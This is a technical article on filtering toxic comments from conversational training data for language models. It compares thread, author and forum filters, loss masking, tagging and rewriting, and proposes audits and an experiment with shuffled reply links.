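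In practice more threads survive than these figures suggest, because false flags cluster, and several in the same thread remove only that thread. When both comments in a pair were civil, Haiku was 1.83 times as likely to flag the reply if it had flagged the parent.

How much the clustering helps depends on its cause. If a flag on one comment affects only the chance of a flag on its direct replies, 16% of civil ten-comment threads survive filtering by Haiku, instead of 12%. If Haiku instead wrongly flags 33% of civil comments in half of the threads and 4.4% in the other half, the ratio is still 1.83, but about a third of the threads survive, nearly all of them from the group with the lower rate. The surviving threads would then differ from typical civil threads, probably by having fewer people address each other directly.

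Developers can keep many more civil threads by requiring several flags before a filter drops a thread. If a ten-comment thread needs at least four flags to be dropped, 90% of civil threads survive at Haiku's error rate, even if its mistakes are independent. At Detoxify's 3.8% error rate, a threshold of two flags is enough for 95% to survive. This kind of rule lets isolated insults through, so it works best alongside a rule for individual comments.

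### Dropping forums and authors

When developers estimate how toxic a forum is, random labeling mistakes largely average out over its thousands of comments, but systematic mistakes don't. Yue compared 14 news sites by their share of toxic comments. The raters' labels clearly ranked one site above the other in 74 pairs of sites, and Haiku's labels reversed the order in 16 of those pairs. Two classifiers trained partly on the same raters' labels reversed none. A developer who used Haiku to choose which forums to drop could therefore drop some of the wrong ones.

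For web crawls, the equivalent is a blocklist of websites. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) describes one list of 13 million unsafe domains and another of 4.6 million addresses for spam and adult content, and warns that such lists can exclude a large amount of data. Blocklists take little compute because the filter doesn't have to process any text. But they keep or remove whole sites, so a blocklist couldn't remove the insults on Ana's forum without also removing the recipes.

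Developers can also filter by author. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020) removes everything an author wrote if a safety classifier flags more than 12% of their posts. This rule suits the selection explanation because it removes rude people's posts from every forum they use.

The 12% limit makes sense only if the labeler rarely flags civil comments. Detoxify, at its 3.8% rate, would flag about four of an author's 100 civil comments, and the author would almost certainly stay. Haiku would flag about 19, and the author would have a 95% chance of removal. Authors with few comments are at some risk even with Detoxify, because two false flags in ten comments exceed the limit. These calculations assume that mistakes are independent, but Haiku would wrongly flag more comments from someone who often writes "you".

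### Filters for chatbot training data

To train Microsoft's DialoGPT, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) turned each Reddit branch, from the opening post to a comment nobody answered, into one training example. They dropped any example whose target reply contained a phrase from a large blocklist, and they excluded many subreddits likely to contain offensive material.

In Ana's thread, this filter would drop the branch ending with Carla if "moron" was on the list, and keep the branch ending with Dev. This looks like the result of the best pair rule, which removes toxic replies but keeps toxic parents as context. But DialoGPT's training treats every comment after the first as a target. If the filter checked only the last comment in each branch, the model would still have learned to write Bruno's insult from the branch the filter kept.

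The filter seems to have reduced swearing much more than offensiveness. Baheti and colleagues searched the offensive replies in their collection for 378 offensive words and patterns, and found at least one in 3.35% of DialoGPT's, 39.59% of GPT-3's and 66.47% of Reddit users'. But when they gave DialoGPT 500 threads that ended in an offensive comment, their classifier labeled 29.6% of its replies offensive, compared with 29.8% of Reddit users' replies in another 500 such threads.

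This comparison is imperfect because nobody trained an unfiltered DialoGPT, so the filter's own effect is unknown, and because the classifier was less accurate on DialoGPT's replies than on other comments. Human judges found a similar rate, however, labeling 26% of its replies to offensive comments as offensive. A blocklist can't catch "I know, right?" in reply to an offensive comment, or an insult made of ordinary words. Zhang and colleagues withheld the code for generating replies because the model was occasionally toxic.

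*A Talker Ensemble* (Chorowski, Łańcucki and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier chatbot that answered users with replies from Reddit. The researchers found that filtering with a list of banned words was not enough, so they trained a small network to rate pairs of comments. A pair was labeled toxic for training if either comment contained a banned word. They also added a copy of each toxic pair with the banned words removed, still labeled toxic, so that the network would learn what kinds of conversation surround those words.

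This method can find hostility that contains no swearing, but it also teaches the network that a patient answer to an insult is toxic. In the pair table, 139,500 pairs have at least one toxic comment, and the reply is civil in 63,500 of them (46%). Mislabeling these replies is a small problem for a chatbot that can stay silent or choose another reply, but a large one for a model that has to learn how to answer hostile users.

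*Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* describes a similar rule for individual replies, which removes a reply from the training data if the classifier flags either the reply or its context. With a perfect labeler, this rule would remove all 76,000 toxic replies from the million pairs, along with every civil reply to a toxic comment. False flags would also remove pairs in which both comments are civil. If mistakes were independent, Detoxify, with a false-flag rate of 3.8%, would remove 7% of these pairs, and Haiku would remove 34%.

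After that filter, the model would have no examples of how to answer an insult, unless the classifier had missed some. One remedy is a separate safety layer that checks messages while the chatbot is running. Baheti and colleagues say Facebook's Blender used one, which blocked replies when it detected an offensive message. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* points out that anyone who downloads an open model can remove such a layer, and proposes "baking in" the safe behavior through training instead. According to Baheti and colleagues, this work trained chatbots to change the subject when a conversation became sensitive. The model then learns a response that developers chose instead of the many ways people have answered insults.

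### Keeping an insult as context

Loss masking lets a model read an insult without learning to write it. The sum that training tries to lower then includes only the civil tokens:

masked loss = −Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), for each civil token xᵢ

In the branch Ana–Bruno–Dev, the model isn't trained to predict Bruno's words, but they stay in the context when it predicts Dev's. The model can therefore learn how a patient person answers remarks like Bruno's.

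*Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) tested masking on OLMo 1B, an open model trained on Dolma. The researchers took the model from shortly before the end of its pretraining and trained it on about four billion more tokens, replacing 5% of the usual text with Reddit documents that Dolma's toxicity filter would have rejected. They masked every sentence that a classifier did not score as clearly civil.

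Nearly half of the text in the rejected documents was in clearly civil sentences, and only 16% was in sentences that the classifier rated almost certainly toxic. Masking kept a lot of harmless writing that deleting whole documents would have discarded.

The researchers measured the toxicity of each model's continuations of 2,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. They also tested whether a simple classifier could tell toxic news comments from civil ones using only the model's internal activations. The model trained normally on the Reddit text wrote much more toxic text than the others. The model that saw none of it wrote the least, but the classifier performed worst on its activations. Masking led to better classification than ordinary training on the same text, and to far less toxic output. This advantage remained after the researchers trained the models to follow instructions.

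Including the toxic sentences seems to matter for recognition, because adding only the civil Reddit sentences didn't improve it. Masking did not eliminate toxic output. In shorter runs with increasing amounts of toxic text, the masked model's toxicity rose too, but much less than with ordinary training.

Wang and colleagues also tested a harsher version that penalises the model for giving a toxic token a high probability p, by adding −log(1 − p) to the loss for that token. This also reduced toxic output, but the model was worse at predicting civil Reddit comments than the one trained with masking. Wrongly flagged text does more damage under this version because the model learns to avoid ordinary words, so they applied the penalty only to the sentences with the highest toxicity scores.

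Another experiment shows that a model can learn from the text around masked words without learning to write those words. The researchers trained OLMo on facts about invented authors and masked the authors' names. The model used a name in 4% of its answers, compared with 34% after ordinary training. It still answered 21% of questions fully correctly, compared with 28% after ordinary training and 3.5% without any training on these authors.

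None of these experiments used linked conversations. The Reddit text had gone through Dolma's pipeline, which stores each comment separately, so the context for a civil sentence was probably an earlier sentence by the same person. The tests also did not include answering an insult. Masking should work in a reply tree for the same mathematical reason, but the prediction that it makes a model more patient is untested.

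Masking also handles labeling mistakes better than thread-level deletion. At Haiku's false-alarm rate, a civil ten-comment thread loses about two comments as training targets, and those two remain as context for the rest. A rule that drops threads for a single flag would probably delete the whole thread. But if the labeler catches Bruno's comment and misses Carla's, the model still learns to answer an insult with an insult, just as it would without masking.

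### Tagging toxic text

With tags, a model learns to write both toxic and civil text, and developers choose which kind it produces. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) calls this conditional training. A program scores each piece of text, and the developers put a "good" or "bad" tag in front of it depending on whether the score passes a threshold. The model trains on all the text, including the tags. When people use the finished model, the developers start its output with the "good" tag.

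In *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), the researchers put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line. During generation, they set the probability of both markers to zero so the model can't switch to "bad" halfway through. The threshold matters as much as for deletion, because a stricter one leaves less text with the "good" marker.

The 2023 paper found that tagging throughout pretraining reduced offensive output much more than training a model normally and adding tags only in a later stage of up to 1.6 billion tokens. It argues that the model should learn people's preferences during pretraining, while the unwanted text stays in the data.

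Tags worked less well when Baheti and colleagues added them to DialoGPT after its original training. With a tag for inoffensive replies, the share of replies to offensive comments that were themselves offensive stayed at 29.6%, and the share that agreed with the comments rose from 13.8% to 22.4%, as measured by their classifiers. Tags for both inoffensive and neutral replies lowered these figures to 20.6% and 11.4%. Training only on replies that met both conditions lowered them further, to 18.2% and 9.0%. DialoGPT had already been trained on 147 million untagged examples, so these results are weak evidence of how well tags work when used from the beginning.

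Tagging each message in a conversation as "good" or "bad" could show a model what a civil answer to an insult looks like. Bruno's comment would have a "bad" tag, and Dev's reply would have a "good" one. A chatbot would then need a tag for each message it received as well as for its own reply. But if a labeler tagged the reply "I know, right?" as good, the model would learn to agree politely with insults.

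Wang and colleagues object that a tagged model still learns to produce toxic text, so anyone who controls an open model could elicit it by changing the tag. Masking leaves less toxic behavior for that person to recover. But researchers who train a model to simulate forum users may choose tags because they want to be able to turn hostility on.

### Rewriting toxic comments

Rewriting keeps a comment's subject and removes its hostility. *Detoxification for LLM* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that prompts a language model to rewrite toxic text politely. At each step, the method suppresses words that a smaller model trained on toxic text favors much more strongly than the main model does. It produces several versions and keeps the one that best combines a low Detoxify score with a meaning close to the original.

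The researchers rewrote a collection of hate speech, trained existing models on the result, and had every model continue each toxic prompt 25 times. For GPT2-XL, a model from 2019, the chance that at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic fell from 0.42 to 0.18. The method also worked on three larger models.

These results show that further training on rewritten text can make an existing model less toxic, but not what would happen if developers rewrote the whole pretraining corpus. Detoxify helped to choose the rewritten texts and also scored the models' output, which can hide Detoxify's mistakes. Shao and colleagues rewrote separate texts, so they did not have to keep a conversation consistent.

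Rewriting one comment in a thread changes the meaning of its replies. If the filter rewrites Bruno's comment to say politely that he wouldn't spend money on an induction hob, but misses Carla's reply, she calls him a moron for no reason. A reply that objects to the word "idiot" makes no sense if the word is gone. Rewriting both Bruno's and Carla's comments makes the conversation pleasant, but Dev's reply is then no longer an example of patience. A rewriting program would have to read the whole branch and revise the replies together.

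### Filtering by what might come next

In *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021), Ngo, Raterink and colleagues at the AI company Cohere used a language model to find harmful web pages that contain no banned words. They wrote short statements of the views they wanted to remove and placed each one after the beginning of a page. The model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, then calculated how likely the statement was to come next. A high probability suggests that the page expresses similar views.

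After removing pages with words on a blocklist, the researchers used this method to cut the corpus by a further 3.7%. Models trained on what was left had lower maximum toxicity scores than models trained with the blocklist alone or with no filter. But many of the pages that scored highly were harmless. Eleven human evaluators sorted a sample from the top-scoring 10% and the rest:

| Content | Top-scoring pages | Other pages |
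|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9.43% | 0.66% |
| Explains a sensitive topic or argues against harmful views | 5.86% | 0.80% |
| Harmless | 83.16% | 92.66% |
| Unreadable or not in English | 1.55% | 5.88% |

The method therefore finds harmful pages far more often than chance would, but it also picks out six pages of explanation or counterspeech for every ten harmful ones. The evaluators' figures cover the whole top-scoring group, so the pages the final threshold removed may have had a different mix.

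Developers could adapt the method to threads by using an insult as the test statement. The filter would then remove conversations in which an insult seemed a likely next comment. This would catch a quarrel before anyone swore, but it would also remove Bruno's comment along with Dev's calm answer, for the same reason the original method picked out counterspeech. The original method also uses at most the first few hundred tokens of each page. On a flattened forum page, that might cover Ana's question but miss a fight further down.

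### Choosing a rule for each format

The best rule depends partly on which reply links are kept when the reply trees are converted to text, so developers who want to filter whole conversations should do so before the conversion.

| Format | Suitable rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic format | Delete toxic comments, or mask toxic sentences in long ones | An insult gives no context to anyone else's reply |
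| Flattened web page | Mask toxic passages, and drop pages only when much of the text is toxic | The filter can't tell which replies belong to an insult |
| Single branch as dialogue | Mask toxic comments in every copy | The same insult can appear in several branches |
| Context and response pair | Drop the pair if the response is toxic, and train only on responses | A toxic parent can stay as context without further masking |
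| Full tree | Mask toxic comments | Removing a parent can leave its replies under the wrong comment |

If Emil's remark came just before Bruno's in an indented tree, filtering out Bruno's comment would make Carla and Dev appear to be answering Emil.

For training an assistant, linked pairs with civil responses are the most useful, even when the parent comment is toxic. The labeler should read both comments and also exclude responses that agree with an insult, as Baheti and colleagues did when they selected neutral replies. However, they also left out replies that disagreed, because their classifier had identified only about 10,000 with high confidence, compared with 75,000 that agreed. An assistant that should defend Ana needs examples of disagreement, so developers may have to find or write them separately.

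For general pretraining, masking is the most promising rule when developers want a model that recognises hostility but seldom writes it. Tags are better if some users need realistic hostile text, for example to test a moderation system. Rewriting suits training data that matters for its facts rather than for the exchange between people, such as questions and answers about cookware.

Dropping whole threads or forums makes sense when toxic comments make up a large share of the text, or when checking every comment is impractical. This would be a poor choice for Ana's forum if most threads are about pans and only a few include someone like Bruno.

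## What filtering costs and how to test it

Removing toxic text from training data makes a model less likely to write it, but also leaves the model fewer examples for learning to recognize it. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, measured both effects in models with 1.5 billion parameters, which are small by today's standards. They filtered C4, a cleaned 2019 snapshot of the web, by removing documents that scored above a chosen toxicity cut-off on Perspective, and trained each model on a different version.

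To test output, the researchers had each model continue each prompt from RealToxicityPrompts 25 times and counted the prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation. To test recognition, they trained each model further on labeled examples of toxic text and measured how well it separated toxic from civil text. The last column gives the change relative to the unfiltered model.

| Documents removed | Data kept | Toxic prompts continued toxically | Civil prompts continued toxically | Change in recognition |
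|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 84.6% | 41.8% | – |
| Scores above 0.9 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 40.3% | −0.9% |
| Scores above 0.7 | 85.8% | 71.3% | 34.8% | −1.6% |
| Scores above 0.5 | 75.8% | 65.2% | 30.0% | −1.8% |
| Scores above 0.3 | 60.8% | 55.0% | 19.8% | −5.2% |
| Scores below 0.06 | 92.2% | 87.8% | 49.6% | +1.4% |

Filtering reduces recognition of toxic text only slightly until the strictest filter, where most of the loss is on hate speech that people wrote to fool classifiers. Further training on labeled examples did not make up for the missing text. The inverse filter in the last row, which removes the least toxic documents, gave the best recognition and the most toxic output.

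Longpre and colleagues trained each version only once, so the smaller differences could be chance. They also used Perspective both to filter the data and to score the output, which can hide Perspective's mistakes.

The strictest filter also lowered scores on question-answering tests by 2.7%, which Longpre and colleagues suggest could be due to having less training data. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) tests that explanation on a small corpus in which 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing those sentences slightly lowered performance, but removing the same number of civil sentences lowered it just as much, so the loss came from having less text. The models' social bias, however, fell much more when the toxic sentences were removed than when the civil ones were.

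Conversation was a minor source of toxicity in Longpre and colleagues' other experiments, which removed one kind of source at a time from the Pile, another large training corpus. Removing chat logs, emails, subtitles and a technology forum, which made up 1.2% of the data, changed toxic output by 0.4% and recognition of toxicity by 0.1%. Removing books lowered toxic output by 6.2%. A corpus with more forum text might give a different result.

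### Dolma's two thresholds

Dolma's developers tried two cut-offs for the classifiers that remove toxic sentences from web text, and found that the stricter one gave better benchmark scores. A cut-off of 0.4 removed 5.5% to 7.3% of the text, and a cut-off of 0.0004 removed 29.1% to 34.9%. Most sentences scored close to 0 or 1, so the lower cut-off was meant to catch even slightly toxic ones.

Models trained on the more strictly filtered text generally did better, but Dolma's developers chose the looser cut-off of 0.4. Their other filters removed mostly different text, so the losses added up, and the stricter cut-off would have left them short of their three-trillion-token target.

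This seems to contradict Longpre and colleagues, but Dolma's filter removes sentences and can keep the rest of a page, while theirs removes whole documents. Dolma's test models also drew their training text from a much larger pool, so strict filtering probably changed which text they were trained on more than how much. Dolma's benchmarks measured general ability, not toxic output or recognition of toxicity, so they provide little evidence about the trade-off between those two.

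### Adding toxic text on purpose

A model that produces more toxic text after pretraining could still end up less toxic after post-training. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this by training one-billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens of C4 plus text from 4chan. They kept the amount of C4 fixed and raised the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, training each version twice.

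Their explanation starts from the idea that a model represents concepts as directions in its internal activations. It has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions have to overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept j:

entanglement of i = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|

Each v is a concept's direction, scaled to length 1. The result is 0 if the concept's direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as another. If toxicity overlaps heavily with an unrelated concept, suppressing one also disturbs the other. Li and colleagues expected that more examples of toxicity would make its direction more separate from the others.

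They first tested this on a toy model that had to fit 12 features into four dimensions. Features that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the rest, but became less entangled as the researchers added examples of them. The evidence from the language models is less direct. Simple classifiers applied to the activations detected toxic text better in the model trained on 25% 4chan data, by about one percentage point on average.

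The table shows toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, for continuations of ToxiGen prompts. Steering shifts the model's activations away from toxicity as it writes. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers, and preference training (here DPO) trains it on pairs of better and worse answers.

| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
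| A prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |

The 4chan text made the untreated model more toxic, but every treatment left it less toxic than the model trained on C4 alone. With steering, toxicity was lowest at 10% 4chan text and rose beyond that, though it stayed below the C4-only model's level. With fine-tuning and preference training, ToxiGen scores were lowest at 15% and higher at 20%.

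Strong steering made the 10% model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, so the result for weak steering is more useful. Weak steering reduced toxicity to 16.3 and made the model barely worse at general prediction. Medium steering of the model trained without 4chan text harmed prediction more and only reduced toxicity to 28.3.

Adding 4chan text gave the models more informal conversation as well as more toxicity, and the experiment didn't include a version with the same amount of civil forum text, which would show which of these helped. The gain from supervised fine-tuning was under two points. The tests measured continuations of prompts, so they don't show how the models would answer an insult.

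### Later evidence on both sides

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) supports part of Li and colleagues' argument. It finds that filtering out text related to biological threats gives lasting protection against a model learning that material, but notes that filtering toxic text has not worked as well. In two earlier studies, one of them by Li and colleagues, models trained on text filtered for toxicity were sometimes easier to attack after safety training. Filtering may work less well for toxicity because insulting someone takes no specialist knowledge.

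Li and colleagues' evidence on attacks is weak because the difference they found could be due to chance. With strong steering, attacks succeeded on 38.5% of 200 harmful prompts against the model trained with 10% 4chan text and on 46% against the model trained without it.

Other results favor limiting what models learn from toxic text. *DATE-LM* (2025) compares further training on harmless examples alone with further training that includes a small share of unsafe ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, the unsafe examples raised the rate of unsafe answers on one test from 32.0% to 40.7%. This doesn't refute Li and colleagues, who added toxic text before post-training, because unsafe examples at the end of training have no later stage to correct them.

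*IF-GUIDE* (2025) estimates which tokens in the training data contribute most to toxic output and suppresses their effect during training. This cut toxicity to as little as a tenth of the level with no intervention, and as little as a third of the level with methods such as preference training. Like the loss masking that Wang and colleagues tested on Reddit text, it changes what a model learns from toxic text without requiring developers to delete whole documents.

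None of these studies repeats Li and colleagues' experiment, so the 10% figure is a result for one small model and one forum. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the best share of toxic data by testing.

### Losing civil answers to abuse

Civil answers to abuse are a small part of any corpus, so general benchmarks would probably not reveal their loss. Even a rule that judges only the reply would delete some of the 63,500 civil replies to toxic comments in the earlier example. At the average false-flag rates on news comments, Detoxify would delete about 2,400 and Claude Haiku 5.5 about 11,900. The real numbers could be higher, because people who answer an insult often write "you" or quote the insult.

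Developers can train models on these replies. Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to answer toxic comments. One of their datasets contains 5,020 Reddit conversations with replies that people wrote to counter hate speech. Deleting subtrees would have removed all 2,974 examples that the researchers kept, each of which paired a toxic comment with a human reply of reasonable length.

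No one has directly measured how much counterspeech a pretraining corpus loses to filtering. Developers could replace some of it by adding a few thousand chosen examples in post-training, as Cima and colleagues did. But civil replies don't always work. Cima and colleagues cite a field experiment in which AI replies tailored to hateful posts could increase toxicity, while generic warnings reduced later hateful posting. Keeping the comment that follows each civil reply would let a model learn which replies calmed people down.

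Rewriting loses these examples too, because it removes the insult the reply answers. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) describes an attempt to clean 100,000 reply pairs from 4chan's politics board while keeping any useful facts. The rewritten pairs scored as less toxic than conversations Gemini Pro 1.5 wrote from scratch.

### Losing dialects and identity terms

Toxicity classifiers can mistake a group's ordinary speech, or a neutral mention of the group, for abuse. In a 2021 analysis cited by Longpre and colleagues, Dodge and colleagues found little English text from American minority communities in C4 after filtering. Longpre and colleagues also cite two studies in which methods for reducing toxicity, including data filters, made models worse at handling text from underrepresented groups. They did not test whether filtering had this effect on their own models.

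Filtering whole threads could remove much more civil text than filtering single comments, and widen the gap between communities. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 4% of civil comments in most communities and 12% in a community whose dialect it misreads. Deleting only the flagged comments removes those same shares of civil comments. If flags are independent, dropping every thread that contains one removes 34% of civil ten-comment threads in most communities and 72% in the misread one.

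Mentions of identity groups don't seem to be the main reason classifiers' mistakes cluster in threads. When Yue left out reply pairs that mentioned an identity group, the clustering of false flags on news comments changed by no more than 7% for any classifier. This result doesn't show how often classifiers wrongly flag comments that mention these groups.

A filter can also help and harm the same group. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, removing toxic sentences reduced bias in the models. A filtered model could therefore repeat fewer stereotypes about a community and still perform worse on its members' language. Developers need to measure both effects, using samples from the communities concerned.

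### Measuring the reply risk ratio before and after

The most direct test of a conversation-level filter is to compare the reply risk ratio before and after filtering. People have to supply the labels, because the filter has already removed everything its own classifier would flag.

The raters should label both comments in each pair, because labels for unconnected comments show how common toxicity is but not whether toxic comments reply to each other. To measure how much this matters, Yue assigned each news comment the probability of toxicity implied by Haiku's answers after perfect calibration. Those probabilities alone were compatible with any ratio from 0 to 16.13, while the true ratio by majority vote was 2.39.

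One set of labels can serve both measurements. Developers sample pairs from the unfiltered corpus, have people label them, and check which pairs the filter keeps. If the filter joins an orphaned reply to a comment higher up the thread, developers should also sample the new pairs, since the model will train on those. The number of raters per comment must stay the same, because pooling more raters raises the ratio.

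A simple random sample has to be large. Among 2,000 pairs from the news comments, about 152 would have a toxic parent, and only 25 of those would have a toxic reply. The 95% interval around a ratio of 2.39 would run from about 1.6 to 3.6. Filtering would leave even fewer toxic pairs to count.

Developers should also report the shares behind the ratio. They can use the same labels to calculate what share of civil replies to toxic comments the filter kept, then compare it with the share kept among civil replies to civil comments. This would show whether the filter is more likely to remove a civil reply when it answers a toxic comment.

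### Choosing which comments people label

Threadsafe, a method from Yue's 2026 paper, makes better use of a limited number of human labels. It uses a classifier or language model to select the comments worth labeling, then uses the human labels to correct the model's predictions.

Threadsafe uses the first tenth of the labels on a pilot sample of comments with different scores and reply depths. It fits a statistical model to these labels to predict the probability p that each remaining comment is toxic. It then selects more comments in four rounds, refitting the model after each one. Comments are more likely to be chosen if they have a large effect on the result and their predictions are uncertain. For equally influential comments, the chance of selection is roughly proportional to √(p(1 − p)), so a comment with p = 0.5 is about five times as likely to be chosen as one with p = 0.01. Threadsafe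 chooses at least a tenth of each round at random, in case some predictions near 0 or 1 are wrong.

To estimate the number of toxic comments, the method adds up the predictions and corrects them:

estimate = Σ pᵢ + Σ (zᵢ − pᵢ) ÷ πᵢ

The first sum covers all comments and the second covers only the labeled ones. The human label zᵢ is 1 for toxic and 0 for civil, and πᵢ is the probability that comment i was selected for labeling. Suppose the model gives each of 1,000 comments a 10% chance of being toxic, which implies 100 toxic comments in total. People label 100 comments, each selected with a one-in-ten chance, and find 14 toxic ones, 4 more than the 10 implied by the model's probabilities. Each labeled comment represents ten, so the correction adds 40 and the estimate is 140.

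Because the selection probabilities are known, this correction is right on average even if the classifier is badly biased, though a poor classifier makes the estimate less precise. Estimates of trends, such as the change in toxicity with depth, also weight each comment, and those far from the average depth count most.

For the reply risk ratio, Threadsafe selects pairs instead of single comments and estimates the number of pairs of each kind. The result has a small bias because it is a ratio of two estimates. Yue tested the method by simulating audits of collections that people had already fully labeled. The method's 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time.

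About 1,000 labels were enough to rule out the false rise in toxicity with depth in Haiku's results. Detecting a labeler's error in the reply risk ratio took more, usually 8,000 to 16,000 labels on news comments, and sometimes 16,000 were not enough. Threadsafe's intervals for the ratio were typically 20% narrower than those from random sampling, which would need roughly 1.6 times as many labels to match them. On one of the Reddit collections and on chatbot conversations, Threadsafe was no better than random sampling.

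Yue used Threadsafe to check labelers and not filters, but the same method should work on a corpus before and after filtering.

### An experiment with shuffled replies

An audit shows how a filter changes the text, but not whether models learn to retaliate from reply links. *The CRINGE Loss* (2022) assumes they do, stating that chatbots trained on online conversations tend to learn to answer toxicity with toxicity. No published study appears to have tested this by changing only the links.

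*Using In-Context Learning to Improve Dialogue Safety* (2023) is the nearest match, though it changed the links between messages and replies in prompts rather than in training data. It gave models example conversations with safe replies before asking them to respond. Shuffling all the messages among the examples harmed performance most. Shuffling only the safe replies did no harm, so the models seemed to need examples of safe replies following unsafe messages, even if the replies didn't fit the messages. Training might work differently, because a model sees far more pairs and its parameters change.

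A training experiment could use four versions of the same comments. The last column assumes that the threads resemble Yue's news comments.

| Version | Text before each reply | Reply risk ratio in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| True links | The comment it answered | 2.39 |
| Shuffled within each article | Another comment under the same article | About 1.4 |
| Shuffled across the corpus | A comment from anywhere | About 1 |
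| No links | Nothing | Not defined |

Two kinds of shuffling are necessary because shuffling across the corpus also removes the topic that a comment and its reply share, so a model could learn to ignore the previous comment. Shuffling within an article keeps the topic and the general mood, so a difference between the first two versions would come from who answered whom.

In every version, the model should train on each comment once as a reply, with the loss masked for the text before it, so that all the models learn to write the same words the same number of times. The rest of the pretraining data should be identical across models and contain as few other threads as possible.

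The researchers would then give each model toxic and civil comments it had not seen and have human raters label its replies. The comments should come in pairs on the same subject, such as Bruno's remark about induction hobs and a polite version of it. The raters should also record whether a reply agrees with an insult.

If all four models became equally hostile after toxic prompts, they would probably be matching the prompts' tone. If the model trained with true links reacted much more strongly than the one trained on replies shuffled within articles, the links would be the cause. That would be a clear reason to use a filter that targets reply chains.

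If the models reproduced the rates in their data exactly, the gap between replies to toxic and civil prompts would be about 9.5 percentage points with true links and 2.7 with links shuffled within articles. About 600 prompts of each kind per model would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between these two gaps. If the models learned only half of that difference, the test would need about 2,400 of each kind. Each version should also be trained several times, because two models trained on the same data can behave differently.

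All the models should then go through the same post-training and be tested again. Differences from pretraining can survive this stage. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares models trained on either web text or safety-related text in the last 500 million tokens of pretraining. After the same fine-tuning and preference training, the web-text models scored 51.2 for erosion of safe behavior on one set of unsafe prompts, and the safety-text models scored 35.7 (lower is better). Li and colleagues' results show that post-training can also reverse a ranking, so both tests are needed.

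A third test could check for retaliation after some harmless further training. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) takes a similar approach, testing its models' resistance to attacks after training them on mathematics problems. If retaliation returned, post-training would only have hidden it.

*Scaling Language Models* (2021), a study of DeepMind's Gopher models, reports that larger models matched the toxicity of their prompts more closely, up to about seven billion parameters. An experiment that used only one-billion-parameter models could therefore miss an effect that appears in larger ones.

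A university laboratory could afford a first version of the test. Each of Li and colleagues' models took less than 12 hours to train on 16 Nvidia H100 processors. Training four versions three times each at that scale would take about 2,300 processor-hours. Post-training and human labels would add to the cost.
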